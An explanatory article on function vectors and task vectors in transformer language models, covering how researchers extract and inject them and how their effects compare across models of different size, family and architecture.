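# How function vectors depend on model size and architecture

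## What a function vector is and how one is extracted

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers take from inside a language model while it processes worked examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. Adding those numbers to the model's internal state on a new prompt without examples makes the model carry out the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* and tested such vectors on more than 40 fairly simple tasks, in open models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar vector at about the same time using a simpler method.

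Both groups wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model continues with "small". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that researchers also use the term more broadly, to mean that models predict later tokens (words or pieces of words) better than earlier ones. Work on function vectors concerns the ability to pick up a task from a few examples.

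### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind most large language models. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. At each layer two kinds of component compute something and add it to the vector: attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on one token at a time. The running total is the residual stream. For the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next, Todd and colleagues write it as

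$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ and $a_{\ell j}$ are the outputs of the multilayer perceptron and head $j$ in layer $\ell$. A final step converts the last layer's state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A head's output is a weighted sum. The head computes a vector $v$ from each token up to and including the current one, then adds these vectors using weights that sum to one. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write the contribution to token $j$ as $z_j = \sum_{i \le j} p_q(x_i)\,v(x_i)$, where $p_q(x_i)$ is the weight on token $i$. Each head computes this sum in a space narrower than the residual stream, and a matrix then projects the result up to the stream's full width. The original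 description of the transformer concatenates the heads' outputs before this projection. Applying a separate slice of the matrix to each head's output and adding the results is equivalent, and it separates out each head's contribution, which the method depends on.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the entries of these matrices, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Todd and colleagues did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. It has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in total, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

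### Averaging a whole layer

Todd and colleagues first tested a cruder vector than the function vector. They gave GPT-J prompts containing examples of antonyms, recorded the state $h_\ell$ at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these states. Then they gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the average to its state at the same layer. When they added it at layer 12, GPT-J produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

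So the average state carries the task in some form, but it also carries everything else that the components have written into the residual stream by that point, most of which presumably has nothing to do with antonyms. To isolate the task information, they looked for the components that write it. They searched only the attention heads, because a transformer uses heads to move information from one token to another, and information about the task has to get from the examples to the last token.

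### From single heads to one vector

The extraction starts with an average for each head. For a task $t$, Todd and colleagues ran the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples and a query, and averaged the output of every head at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They kept only prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer highest, so the averages describe in-context learning that works.

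Next they broke the task on purpose. In a second set of prompts they shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The format and the vocabulary survive, but the pairs no longer demonstrate a rule. (Some of the task still leaks through. Across six tasks, GPT-J got 39.1% right on shuffled prompts and only 5.5% on prompts with no examples at all.)

While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head with that head's average from the correct prompts, and left every other head alone. The causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

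$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $\tilde p$. A head unrelated to the task should score about zero, while a head that carries the concept of "opposite" to the last token should raise the probability of "small", even though the examples in the prompt are nonsense.

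One prompt and one task prove little, so the score that counts is an average over shuffled prompts and then over tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{\text{tasks } t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big[\,\underset{\text{shuffled prompts } \tilde p \text{ for } t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

This average indirect effect is the head's function vector score. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues averaged over 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts each. They left out tasks on which the model, despite ten correct examples, did no better than always giving the most common answer. Even the highest-scoring head in GPT-J reached only about 0.053, which means that restoring its average activation raised the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points.

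The search requires about 200,000 separate interventions (448 heads times 450 prompts), even for a model that is small by current standards. Adler and colleagues choose heads with less compute by measuring how far a head's output departs from what its average attention pattern would predict. This takes one forward pass, and they report accuracy comparable to that of the causal search.

Todd and colleagues then took the highest-scoring heads as a set $\mathcal A$ and added up their averages. The sum is the function vector:

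$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task and only the averages change, so the antonym vector and the English-to-French vector come from the same heads. The scores broken down by task give some support to this choice, since mostly the same heads stand out each time. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a 2025 paper that otherwise follows the procedure closely, instead picks heads for each task separately.

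The number of heads to include is also a matter of judgement. Todd and colleagues used ten for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off around there. They kept roughly the same proportion for larger models, about 2% of all heads, which meant 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion one. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) instead uses 100 heads for the 7-billion Llama 2, close to a tenth of the total, and 100 for each of several newer Llama models. "The function vector" of the same model can therefore be a different sum in different papers.

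### Injection

To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the state at the last token of a new prompt, at one layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The function vector is injected about a third of the way up the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J. A trial counts as a success if the model's top prediction is the first token of the right answer.

The outputs of heads in different layers can be summed and added at a single layer because every layer adds to the same running total, so neighbouring layers share a common space. Todd and colleagues also tested this directly by adding each head's average output at that head's own layer instead. This worked about as well overall, though it did worse on English-to-French translation and better on putting verbs into the past tense.

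With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of words when the antonym vector was added, compared with 24.3% when the layer average was added. Over the six tasks that Todd and colleagues studied most closely, function vectors reached 57.5% and layer averages 9.5%. This gap may slightly overstate the advantage of function vectors, because the six-task comparison used layer 9, while the layer average's antonym result came from layer 12. These percentages cover only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Removing that filter changed the results very little.

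The vector also works in prompts that look nothing like the ones it was extracted from. GPT-J continued the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Given "limitless" in a similar sentence, GPT-J with the vector continued with "finite".

On prompts with examples, the ten chosen heads put most of their attention weight on the answers in those examples. This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which are much better known. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens, in which a head must show both this attention pattern and the copying.

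Only three of GPT-J's ten function vector heads also score high on the matching part of this test. Todd and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute to function vectors but do not fully account for them.

### Why the vector triggers a computation

Todd and colleagues claim that the antonym vector triggers later parts of the model that turn "big" into "small", rather than making the change itself. An older, rival explanation is that the vector is a fixed offset between related words. In many systems that represent words as vectors, adding the same offset leads from France to Paris and from Italy to Rome. If function vectors were offsets of this kind, there would be little new in them.

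Antonyms show that a function vector cannot simply be a fixed offset between word vectors. Suppose an offset $v$ takes each word to its opposite. If $w$ and $w'$ are the vectors for "big" and "small", then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$. Together these give $w + 2v = w$, so $v$ must be zero and the two words must have the same vector. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday back to Monday, so that offset would also have to be zero, since $7v = 0$. Yet a single function vector can handle such loops. With a "next item" vector added, GPT-J answers "December" with "January" and "z" with "a".

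This rules out an exact offset, but not a vector that merely makes a whole class of words more likely while the model's ordinary processing selects the answer. Todd and colleagues tested that possibility by decoding function vectors directly into vocabulary, as if they were final states. The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which are words about opposition rather than a list of answers. They then built an artificial vector that decodes to the same top 100 words with nearly the same probabilities. It scored 4.8% on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real one. A vector built to match all 50,000 words in the vocabulary scored 39.6%, but that many constraints must determine most of a 4,096-number vector, so this copy was probably close to the original.

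The result is less clear for other tasks. On country capitals, the 100-word copy reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, so boosting city names seems to account for a fair part of the vector's effect.

The evidence from layers is more convincing. Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers, and past roughly two thirds of the way up their effect drops sharply, to near zero. A vector that pushed directly towards the right word should work as well at the last layer as at any other, because the residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it. The layers after the point where a function vector is added must therefore act on it before the model produces an answer.

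*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint by a single independent author, finds much the same in six newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf defines the vector differently, as the average state on prompts with examples minus the average state on prompts without them. In the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the best layer for antonyms averaged about 11 out of 32, again a third of the way up. For country capitals, injecting the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, although the right capital hardly ever appeared among the top ten tokens when he decoded the model's intermediate states on prompts without the vector.

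Part of that last contrast may come from the scoring, because Nadaf counts an injection as successful if the answer appears anywhere in five generated tokens, while decoding is checked only against the next token. A small trained network also recovered the answer from intermediate states in five of the ten cases where direct decoding had failed. Neither point affects the finding about layers. Nadaf also reports that injection works best on tasks the model can already partly do without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models), as one would expect if the vector draws on abilities the model already has.

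*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) hypothesizes that function vectors help execute a task, while separate "concept vectors", which come from other heads in similar layers, help detect it. Another hypothesis in the paper is that the concept-vector heads are partly a backup.

### The task vector

Hendel and colleagues extract a task vector without searching for heads. They give the model a few examples of a task, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum" and an arrow. The task vector is the whole state at the arrow after some layer $L$. They use a dummy query so that the vector cannot depend on the real one. They then run the model on a prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow, and replace the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the task vector. In this run, the model gets information about the examples only through the vector. They choose $L$ by testing different layers on a separate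 development set.

On 18 tasks, in models from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, task vectors kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or a vector, the models scored 10 to 20%. For antonyms in GPT-J, accuracy was 78% with examples, 68% with the task vector and 43% with neither, so the model already answered many items in this version of the task correctly without help. The 68% is not comparable with the 48.2% reported by Todd and colleagues, who used different words, a different prompt and a different way of selecting test items.

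Hendel and colleagues also tested a task vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. They gave a model examples of verbs being changed to the past tense and patched in the task vector for "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Several vectors in this literature go by similar names, and "task vector" had an earlier life as a term for a direction in a model's weights, which is something else again. The main ones that researchers take from activations are these:

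| Object | What it consists of | How it enters a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer average (Todd and colleagues) | Mean of the whole state at one layer, over many prompts | By addition at the same layer |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Sum of the mean outputs of a few selected heads | By addition at one layer, about a third of the way up |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | The whole state at one layer, from a prompt with a dummy query | By overwriting the state at the same layer |
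| Mean difference (Nadaf) | Mean state with examples minus mean state without | By addition, after scaling by a chosen factor |

Overwriting is more drastic than addition because it deletes what the model had computed at that position. A task vector also includes everything else in the state, relevant or not, and doesn't show which components put the task there. A function vector does show this, but extracting one requires a long search and more settings to choose. The two may still capture much the same thing in practice, since *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) concludes that both methods extract similar kinds of transferable task representation.

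### Why size and architecture are open questions

Every formula for the function vector contains $a_{\ell j}$, the output of an attention head. All the models that Todd and colleagues tested are transformers of the same broad type, and the smallest has 6 billion parameters. A state-space model such as Mamba stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state and has no attention heads to rank, so extracting a function vector from it first requires choosing what to use in place of attention heads. The procedure of Hendel and colleagues transfers more easily because it needs only a state that can be copied and overwritten.

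The method does not always work, even on transformers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that function vectors did not yet work on Google's Gemma 3 models. The paper suggests this may be due to how these models normalise their activations, together with a residual stream that grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so that a vector of ordinary length may be too weak to have much effect in the later layers.

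If a function vector only triggers abilities that a model already has, injecting one into a small model can fail either because no good vector exists or because the model cannot do the task. Accuracy is low in both cases, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone why injection failed.

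## How to compare function vectors across models of different size and design

Comparing models therefore requires tests besides injection, plus a measure of what each model can do when given examples. Researchers use four tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four tests

Injection tests whether adding the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task on a prompt without useful examples. The result depends on the kind of prompt used. On the six main tasks of Todd and colleagues, GPT-J with the vector reached 57.5% accuracy on prompts with no examples but 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers, which already provide some of the information the model needs.

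Ablation tests whether a model needs its function vector heads. Researchers disable these heads while the model reads good examples, then measure how much accuracy it loses. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in 12 transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over prompts from many tasks. This removes what is specific to the current task but keeps the output within its usual range, whereas setting the output to zero could put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

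Yin and Steinhardt compared the loss from ablating function vector heads with the loss from ablating the same number of random heads. Function vector heads also tend to score fairly high as induction heads, so they repeated the test without any head in the top 2% for induction.

Ablation results are easy to over-interpret. Accuracy may barely drop because other heads compensate for the ablated ones, or it may drop a lot because the ablated heads were doing something else that the model needs.

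The function vector score measures what one head can do alone. It is good for choosing heads within a model, but I would not trust it much for comparing models. Todd and colleagues found that the highest score falls from about 0.053 in GPT-J to 0.047 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter version. But the largest model has more than ten times as many heads as GPT-J and may spread the same work over more of them. Each model's score also covers only tasks that model can do, so the tasks can differ between models.

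Procedure matters even more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, replacing a head's output on English prompts with its average output on French ones gives a top score of 0.41 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 11 times the figure for Llama 2 of the same size. The two measurements used different models, but also different tasks, numbers of examples and ways of corrupting the prompt (*Causality ≠ Invariance* replaces the questions instead of shuffling the answers).

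The last test is portability, or whether a vector works in prompts unlike those it came from. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other layouts on GPT-J, such as "input: … output: …". With no examples in the prompt, accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, so the vectors still work in other layouts but lose some of their effect.

Nadaf tested transfer between eight templates per task and found smaller losses. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the loss stayed below ten percentage points for plurals, antonyms and the past tense, and was largest for English to Spanish, at 17.6 points. However, each of his templates names or describes the task, as in "The opposite of big is", so the prompt supplies some of the task information that the vector is meant to supply.

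*Causality ≠ Invariance* changed the format more drastically. Its test prompts mix antonym pairs with English-to-French translations, and the goal is to make the model produce the antonym. For the query "salty", an antonym vector from ordinary English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The shift towards French was substantial in the two models of about 70 billion parameters and negligible in the two of 7 to 8 billion. A larger model's vectors may therefore transfer less well between formats, even if they work well in their own.

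### When the tests disagree

Yin and Steinhardt ran three of the tests on the same models and got conflicting results. Llama 2 7B has very low head scores, yet injection restores most of its accuracy. Injection fails in Pythia 2.8B, even though ablating the function vector heads hurts performance in all 12 models. Across the 12 models, head scores show no clear trend with size, while the ablations suggest that larger models rely more on function vector heads relative to induction heads.

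The same split appears outside transformers. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that ablation hurts the state-space model Mamba-2 about as much as it hurts other models, but that injection barely helps it. They conclude that Mamba-2 uses its heads for something other than retrieving the task. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the heads do carry the task in a form that averaging over prompts destroys or that works only alongside real examples.

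A single head can also do well in a patching test when the full function vector transfers poorly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* took average head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and patched them, one head at a time, into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, although the full vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted a bracket. One likely reason is that the surrounding prompt in the patching test had already set the answer format. When outputs from open-ended prompts were patched into multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised the probability by only 0.01 to 0.02.

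### Recovery

Models also differ in how much accuracy there is to restore. Recovery corrects for this by dividing the gain from injection by the gain from good examples:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{injected} - \text{baseline}}{\text{few-shot} - \text{baseline}}$$

"Few-shot" is the accuracy with good examples in the prompt, and "baseline" the accuracy without them or with shuffled ones.

In an invented example, model A scores 5% at baseline, 40% with examples and 30% with its vector, while model B scores 8%, 95% and 60% in the same conditions. B gains more points from its vector, 52 against 25. But A's vector recovers 25/35, or 71%, of the gain from examples, and B's recovers 52/87, or 60%. A's vector therefore captures the model's own ability better, even though B's vector can make its model do more.

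Leaving out the baseline can make a vector look considerably more effective than it is. In the antonym experiment of Hendel and colleagues, the task vector keeps 87% of GPT-J's few-shot accuracy (68% against 78%). But GPT-J already scored 43% with neither examples nor vector, so the vector recovers only 71% of the improvement that the examples produce (25 of 35 percentage points).

Recovery can exceed 100%. When Todd and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B for the capital of the last country in a list, the model scored 81% with ten examples and 91% with the vector. Recovery is also unstable when examples barely improve accuracy. If a small model gets 4 of 100 queries right without examples and 6 with them, one more correct answer with the vector raises recovery by 50 percentage points. Anyone comparing small models should therefore look at all three accuracies as well as the ratio.

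### The filter on correct answers

Todd and colleagues test only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so few-shot accuracy is 100% by construction and their reported accuracies are already close to recovery. For GPT-J on prompts without examples, recovery is (57.5 − 5.5)/(100 − 5.5), or 55%. With the same vectors on shuffled prompts, it is 85%.

The filter isolates the quality of the vector, but it also hides the fact that a small model can hardly do some tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model answers 4 of 100 queries correctly with examples, and the vector restores 3 of those answers. Its filtered score is 75%. A large model that answers 90 correctly and gets 60 of them back with the vector scores only 67%. The two models are also scored on different queries, because the few that the small model can answer are presumably the easy ones.

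When Todd and colleagues removed the filter for GPT-J as a check, accuracy fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks. To see what this does and does not establish, write $f$ for the share of queries that pass the filter. Accuracy over all queries is then

$$i_{\text{all}} = f\, i_{\text{kept}} + (1-f)\, i_{\text{dropped}}$$

where the terms on the right are the accuracies with the vector on the kept and dropped queries. Removing the filter changes little if the model passes most queries ($f$ near 1), or if the vector does about as well on the ones it fails. The check is reassuring about GPT-J on tasks it can do. It covers no other model, and the filter matters most for a model with a low $f$.

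Some of Todd and colleagues' other results show how low $f$ can get. They scored every query on tasks that require picking the last item of a list and transforming it. GPT-J gave the antonym of the last word only 25% of the time with ten examples, and 2% of the time with the vector, so the filter would have discarded about three quarters of those queries.

### Choices that can pass for an effect of size

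Even with the right measure, a larger model may look better or worse because researchers treated it differently. The settings that Todd and colleagues used are these:

| Model | Heads in total | Heads summed | Share | Injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 14 of 40 |
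| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 26 of 80 |

Between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the number of heads summed to make a function vector rises by a factor of 2.5, while the total number of heads in the model rises by a factor of only 1.6. If the larger model's function vectors do better, some of the gain may come from the extra heads. On GPT-J, performance on some tasks kept improving as the number of heads summed rose above ten.

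Using the same percentage of heads in every model may not be fair either, because the number of heads does not rise steadily with model size. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 1B has 128, so the top 2% means about eight heads in the smaller model and three in the larger. In Pythia 70M, which has 48 heads, it means about one, so the function vector depends heavily on picking the right head.

The injection layer is more consistent, at about a third of the way through the layers in all five models. Using the same relative depth is fair only if the models distribute their computation across layers in similar ways, and they may not. In GPT-NeoX, the highest-scoring heads are in somewhat earlier layers than in the other models. Todd and colleagues also found that accuracy drops most sharply at later layers in the largest models, so a badly chosen layer could reduce a large model's accuracy more.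 They plot accuracy at every layer for all three Llama 2 models, which makes the comparison much safer.

Some papers add the function vector without scaling it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* tunes both the multiplier and the number of heads for each model. The best setting was a vector built from one head and multiplied by 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, and one built from five heads and multiplied by 15 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Since 15 was the largest multiplier tested, the best value for Qwen may be higher.

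Tuning the layer and strength for each model can be fairer than using one setting everywhere, as long as the tuning and the final test use different data. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all the layers and strengths he tried. The maximum of many noisy results tends to be too high, and a deeper model has more layers that could give a high result by chance. If his sweep covered every layer at his eight basic strengths, he tried 336 settings on the 42-layer Gemma 2 and 256 on the 32-layer Llama 3.1.

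Wang and colleagues add each head's average to that head's own output, for between the top 2% and the top 20% of heads, so they don't have to choose a single layer. As a control, they do the same with random heads from outside the top 20%. Adding the averages head by head makes their comparison between designs fairer, but their results aren't comparable with those from adding one summed vector.

Models split words into tokens differently, so a test that scores the first token of the answer may require a whole word from one model and only a fragment from another. A fragment can begin several words, so a model is more likely to match it by chance.

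Wang and colleagues compare only the first tokens of the possible answers and take the most probable one. When the task is to name a capital city, the right capital only has to be more probable than the wrong ones, not more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. This makes the test easier, especially for a model given no examples.

Counting only the top prediction can also hide a vector that partly works. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J got "wolf" wrong, but the log-probability of "lou", the beginning of "loup", rose by 6.3. If the logarithm is natural, "lou" became more than 500 times as probable. A small model could have many near misses like this and still score zero, so a steady improvement with size could look like a sudden one.

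Finally, choosing the heads and testing the vector on the same tasks favours heads that happen to suit those tasks. Yin and Steinhardt guard against this in their ablations by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others, though four of the 19 are variations on existing tasks. For injection, they hold back examples but not whole tasks.

Todd and colleagues choose heads using tasks that include the six they report in most detail. None of the tasks used for selection has its answer in the prompt, but they also test vectors for tasks that require picking an item out of a list. GPT-J picked the right item much more often with the vector than without it, so the chosen heads are useful well beyond the tasks used to select them, at least in that model.

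## Injection results in models from 6 to 70 billion parameters

In 2023, Todd and colleagues reported three models' average accuracy before and after injection on the six tasks they studied most closely: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly when given examples, so few-shot accuracy is treated as 100%. Without examples, injection raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%, recovering (83.8 − 8.2)/(100 − 8.2), or 82%, of the gap to few-shot accuracy.

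| Model | Training tokens | No examples | Recovery | Shuffled answers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 402 billion | 5.5% → 57.5% | 55% | 39.1% → 90.8% | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 472 billion | 6.7% → 57.1% | 54% | 32.5% → 90.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 8.2% → 83.8% | 82% | 52.3% → 96.5% | 93% |

GPT-NeoX has 3.3 times as many parameters as GPT-J, yet its vectors work no better. Llama 2 70B has 3.5 times as many as GPT-NeoX, a similar relative increase, but its accuracy without examples is 27 points higher. Random variation can't explain this difference, since the standard deviation across five seeds is below two points for every model.

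The two steps differ in other ways, though. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both come from the research group EleutherAI and were trained on similar amounts of text. Llama 2 70B comes from Meta and was trained on more than four times as much. Its advantage could therefore come from the extra data, from some other feature of Llama 2, or from size, if size only starts to matter above 20 billion parameters. The results in the table aren't enough to tell which. The choice of tasks is a less likely explanation, because Llama 2 70B beats GPT-J by a similar margin on 34 further tasks (74.2% against 46.1% without examples).

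When the answers in the prompt are shuffled, Llama 2 70B loses most of its advantage, and vectors from the two smaller models do nearly as well. Some of this is a ceiling effect, as accuracy above 90% leaves little room for improvement. But a shuffled prompt also shows the model what kind of answer to give, such as a single French word. The narrower gap therefore suggests that on prompts without examples, the smaller models often fail to settle on the right kind of answer, even when the vector encodes the rule.

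### Llama 2 at different sizes

All three sizes of Llama 2 were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so comparing them removes the difference in data. Todd and colleagues describe the six-task results as largely consistent across sizes, and they published the results as curves without listing the accuracies. The curves also show that vectors for "next item" and "previous item" clearly beat the baseline in every version.

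They do list accuracies for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, and for GPT-J, on eight tasks that involve transforming the last item of a list. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", for example, the right answer on the capital-city version is "Paris". The averages over the eight tasks are unfiltered:

| Model | Ten examples | Function vector, no examples | Vector as a share of ten examples |
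|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 60% | 31% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 78% | 49% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80% | 62% | 77% |

(The last column is not recovery, because the paper gives no baseline for these tasks.)

Llama 2 70B scores barely higher than the 13-billion-parameter version when given examples in the prompt, but 13 points higher with the injected function vector. This is the best evidence in the paper that size itself helps.

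The evidence is still thin, because most of the gain comes from one task, putting the last verb of a list into the past tense. On that task, the vector works 22% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 93% of the time in the 70-billion one. On the other seven tasks, the average success rate is 53% in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one, though the smaller model has the higher rate on three of them.

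The gap between GPT-J and Llama 2 13B is larger, at 18 points. Llama 2 13B has about twice as many parameters as GPT-J and five times as much training data, so the gap looks more like an effect of data or model family than of size.

Todd and colleagues also made a second vector for each of these tasks by combining vectors for simpler ones:

$$v^{*}_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

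Exchanging "first" for "last" in the vector for "capital of the first country" gives a composed vector for "capital of the last country". In GPT-J, this composed vector produces the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples and 15% for the vector extracted from examples of the task itself. So GPT-J is much better at the task than its few-shot accuracy suggests, and the extracted vector doesn't elicit this ability.

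Composed vectors average 43% over the eight tasks in GPT-J, 45% in Llama 2 13B and 65% in Llama 2 70B. Since GPT-J and Llama 2 13B are almost level here, some of the 18-point gap between their extracted vectors probably reflects how well extraction works in each model rather than how well the model can use a good vector. Llama 2 70B leads with both kinds of vector.

### Task vectors in seven models

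Also in 2023, Hendel and colleagues tested more sizes, but with task vectors. The averages below come from their results on 18 tasks and are approximate to within a point or two.

| Model | No examples or vector | Task vector | Few-shot | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 13% | 72% | 83% | 84% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11% | 71% | 82% | 85% |
| Pythia 12B | 11% | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 12% | 69% | 81% | 82% |
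| LLaMA 7B | 13% | 76% | 84% | 89% |
| LLaMA 13B | 15% | 79% | 87% | 90% |
| LLaMA 30B | 16% | 78% | 90% | 84% |

Model size has little effect on how much of the benefit of few-shot examples a task vector recovers. In the LLaMA family, few-shot accuracy rises by six points between 7 and 30 billion parameters, but accuracy with the task vector rises by only about two, so the largest model recovers the smallest share of the benefit. In Pythia, the share rises slightly with size, but accuracy with the vector hardly changes.

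I wouldn't read much into either pattern. Accuracy with the vector always comes in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 test queries per task, or 900 per model. That gives each average a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation from the choice of tasks. The difference between families is clearer, with LLaMA about five or six points more accurate than Pythia at similar sizes when the vector is added.

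Neither of the two 2023 papers shows a clear benefit from size alone up to about 30 billion parameters. Hendel and colleagues tested nothing as large as Llama 2 70B, so their results neither support nor contradict the jump at that size. Task vectors might not show such a jump, because they already recover about 84% in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

GPT-J, the only model in both papers, recovers about 82% with task vectors but 55% with function vectors when the prompt has no examples. Some of that difference comes from the tasks, since a third of those used by Hendel and colleagues involve single letters, such as naming the next letter or changing its case. The difference may also arise because a function vector leaves out some of the information in a whole state about the format and the kind of answer expected. That would fit the much better results of function vectors on shuffled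 prompts.

However, a single task vector doesn't capture everything that examples provide. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) injects vectors into LLaMA 13B and Pythia 12B, on prompts that contain examples with an arrow between each input and its answer. Replacing the states at all the arrows, with a separate vector for each, gives higher accuracy in both models than replacing only the state at the final arrow. Part of the shortfall in the table may therefore come from intervening at only one position in the prompt, which would affect models of any size.

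### How the best layer changes with size

In the tests by Todd and colleagues, the largest models show both the strongest effects and the sharpest fall in accuracy at late layers. The fall comes at a broadly similar relative depth in each model: about two thirds of the way up in GPT-J, around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. A vector injected at that point in Llama 2 70B has almost no effect, even though 32 layers remain, more than GPT-J has in total. The effect presumably depends on whether the vector is injected before the layers that act on it, not on how many layers are left.

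It is less clear why the fall is sharper in larger models. They may divide the work between layers more strictly, so that the range of layers that can receive the task ends abruptly. But some of the sharpness could come from how the curves are plotted, since a model that reaches 84% has further to fall than one that reaches 57%. Dividing each curve by its own peak and plotting it against relative depth would make the comparison fairer.

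The models differ in how accuracy varies with the injection layer, not only in peak accuracy, and this is easier to see on tasks where the answer already appears in the prompt, such as finding the one fruit in a list of animals. In GPT-J, accuracy on these tasks is fairly flat across layers. In Llama 2 13B, injection works better in the earlier layers. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy often drops sharply around layer 48, about where it drops on other tasks. The choice of layer therefore matters much more for these tasks in the largest model than in GPT-J.

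Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors work best at a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models, although the smallest has 32 layers and the largest has 60. The poor results at late layers may arise because the state taken from the example prompt already contains an answer to the dummy query. Overwriting also deletes what the model has computed about the real query. The decline is therefore weaker evidence about where the model reads the task than the decline for function vectors.

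*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that task vectors also work best in the middle layers of three newer models, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The search covered only every third layer in the two smaller models and every sixth in the largest, so it could easily have missed a modest shift in the best layer with model size.

### Larger and newer models

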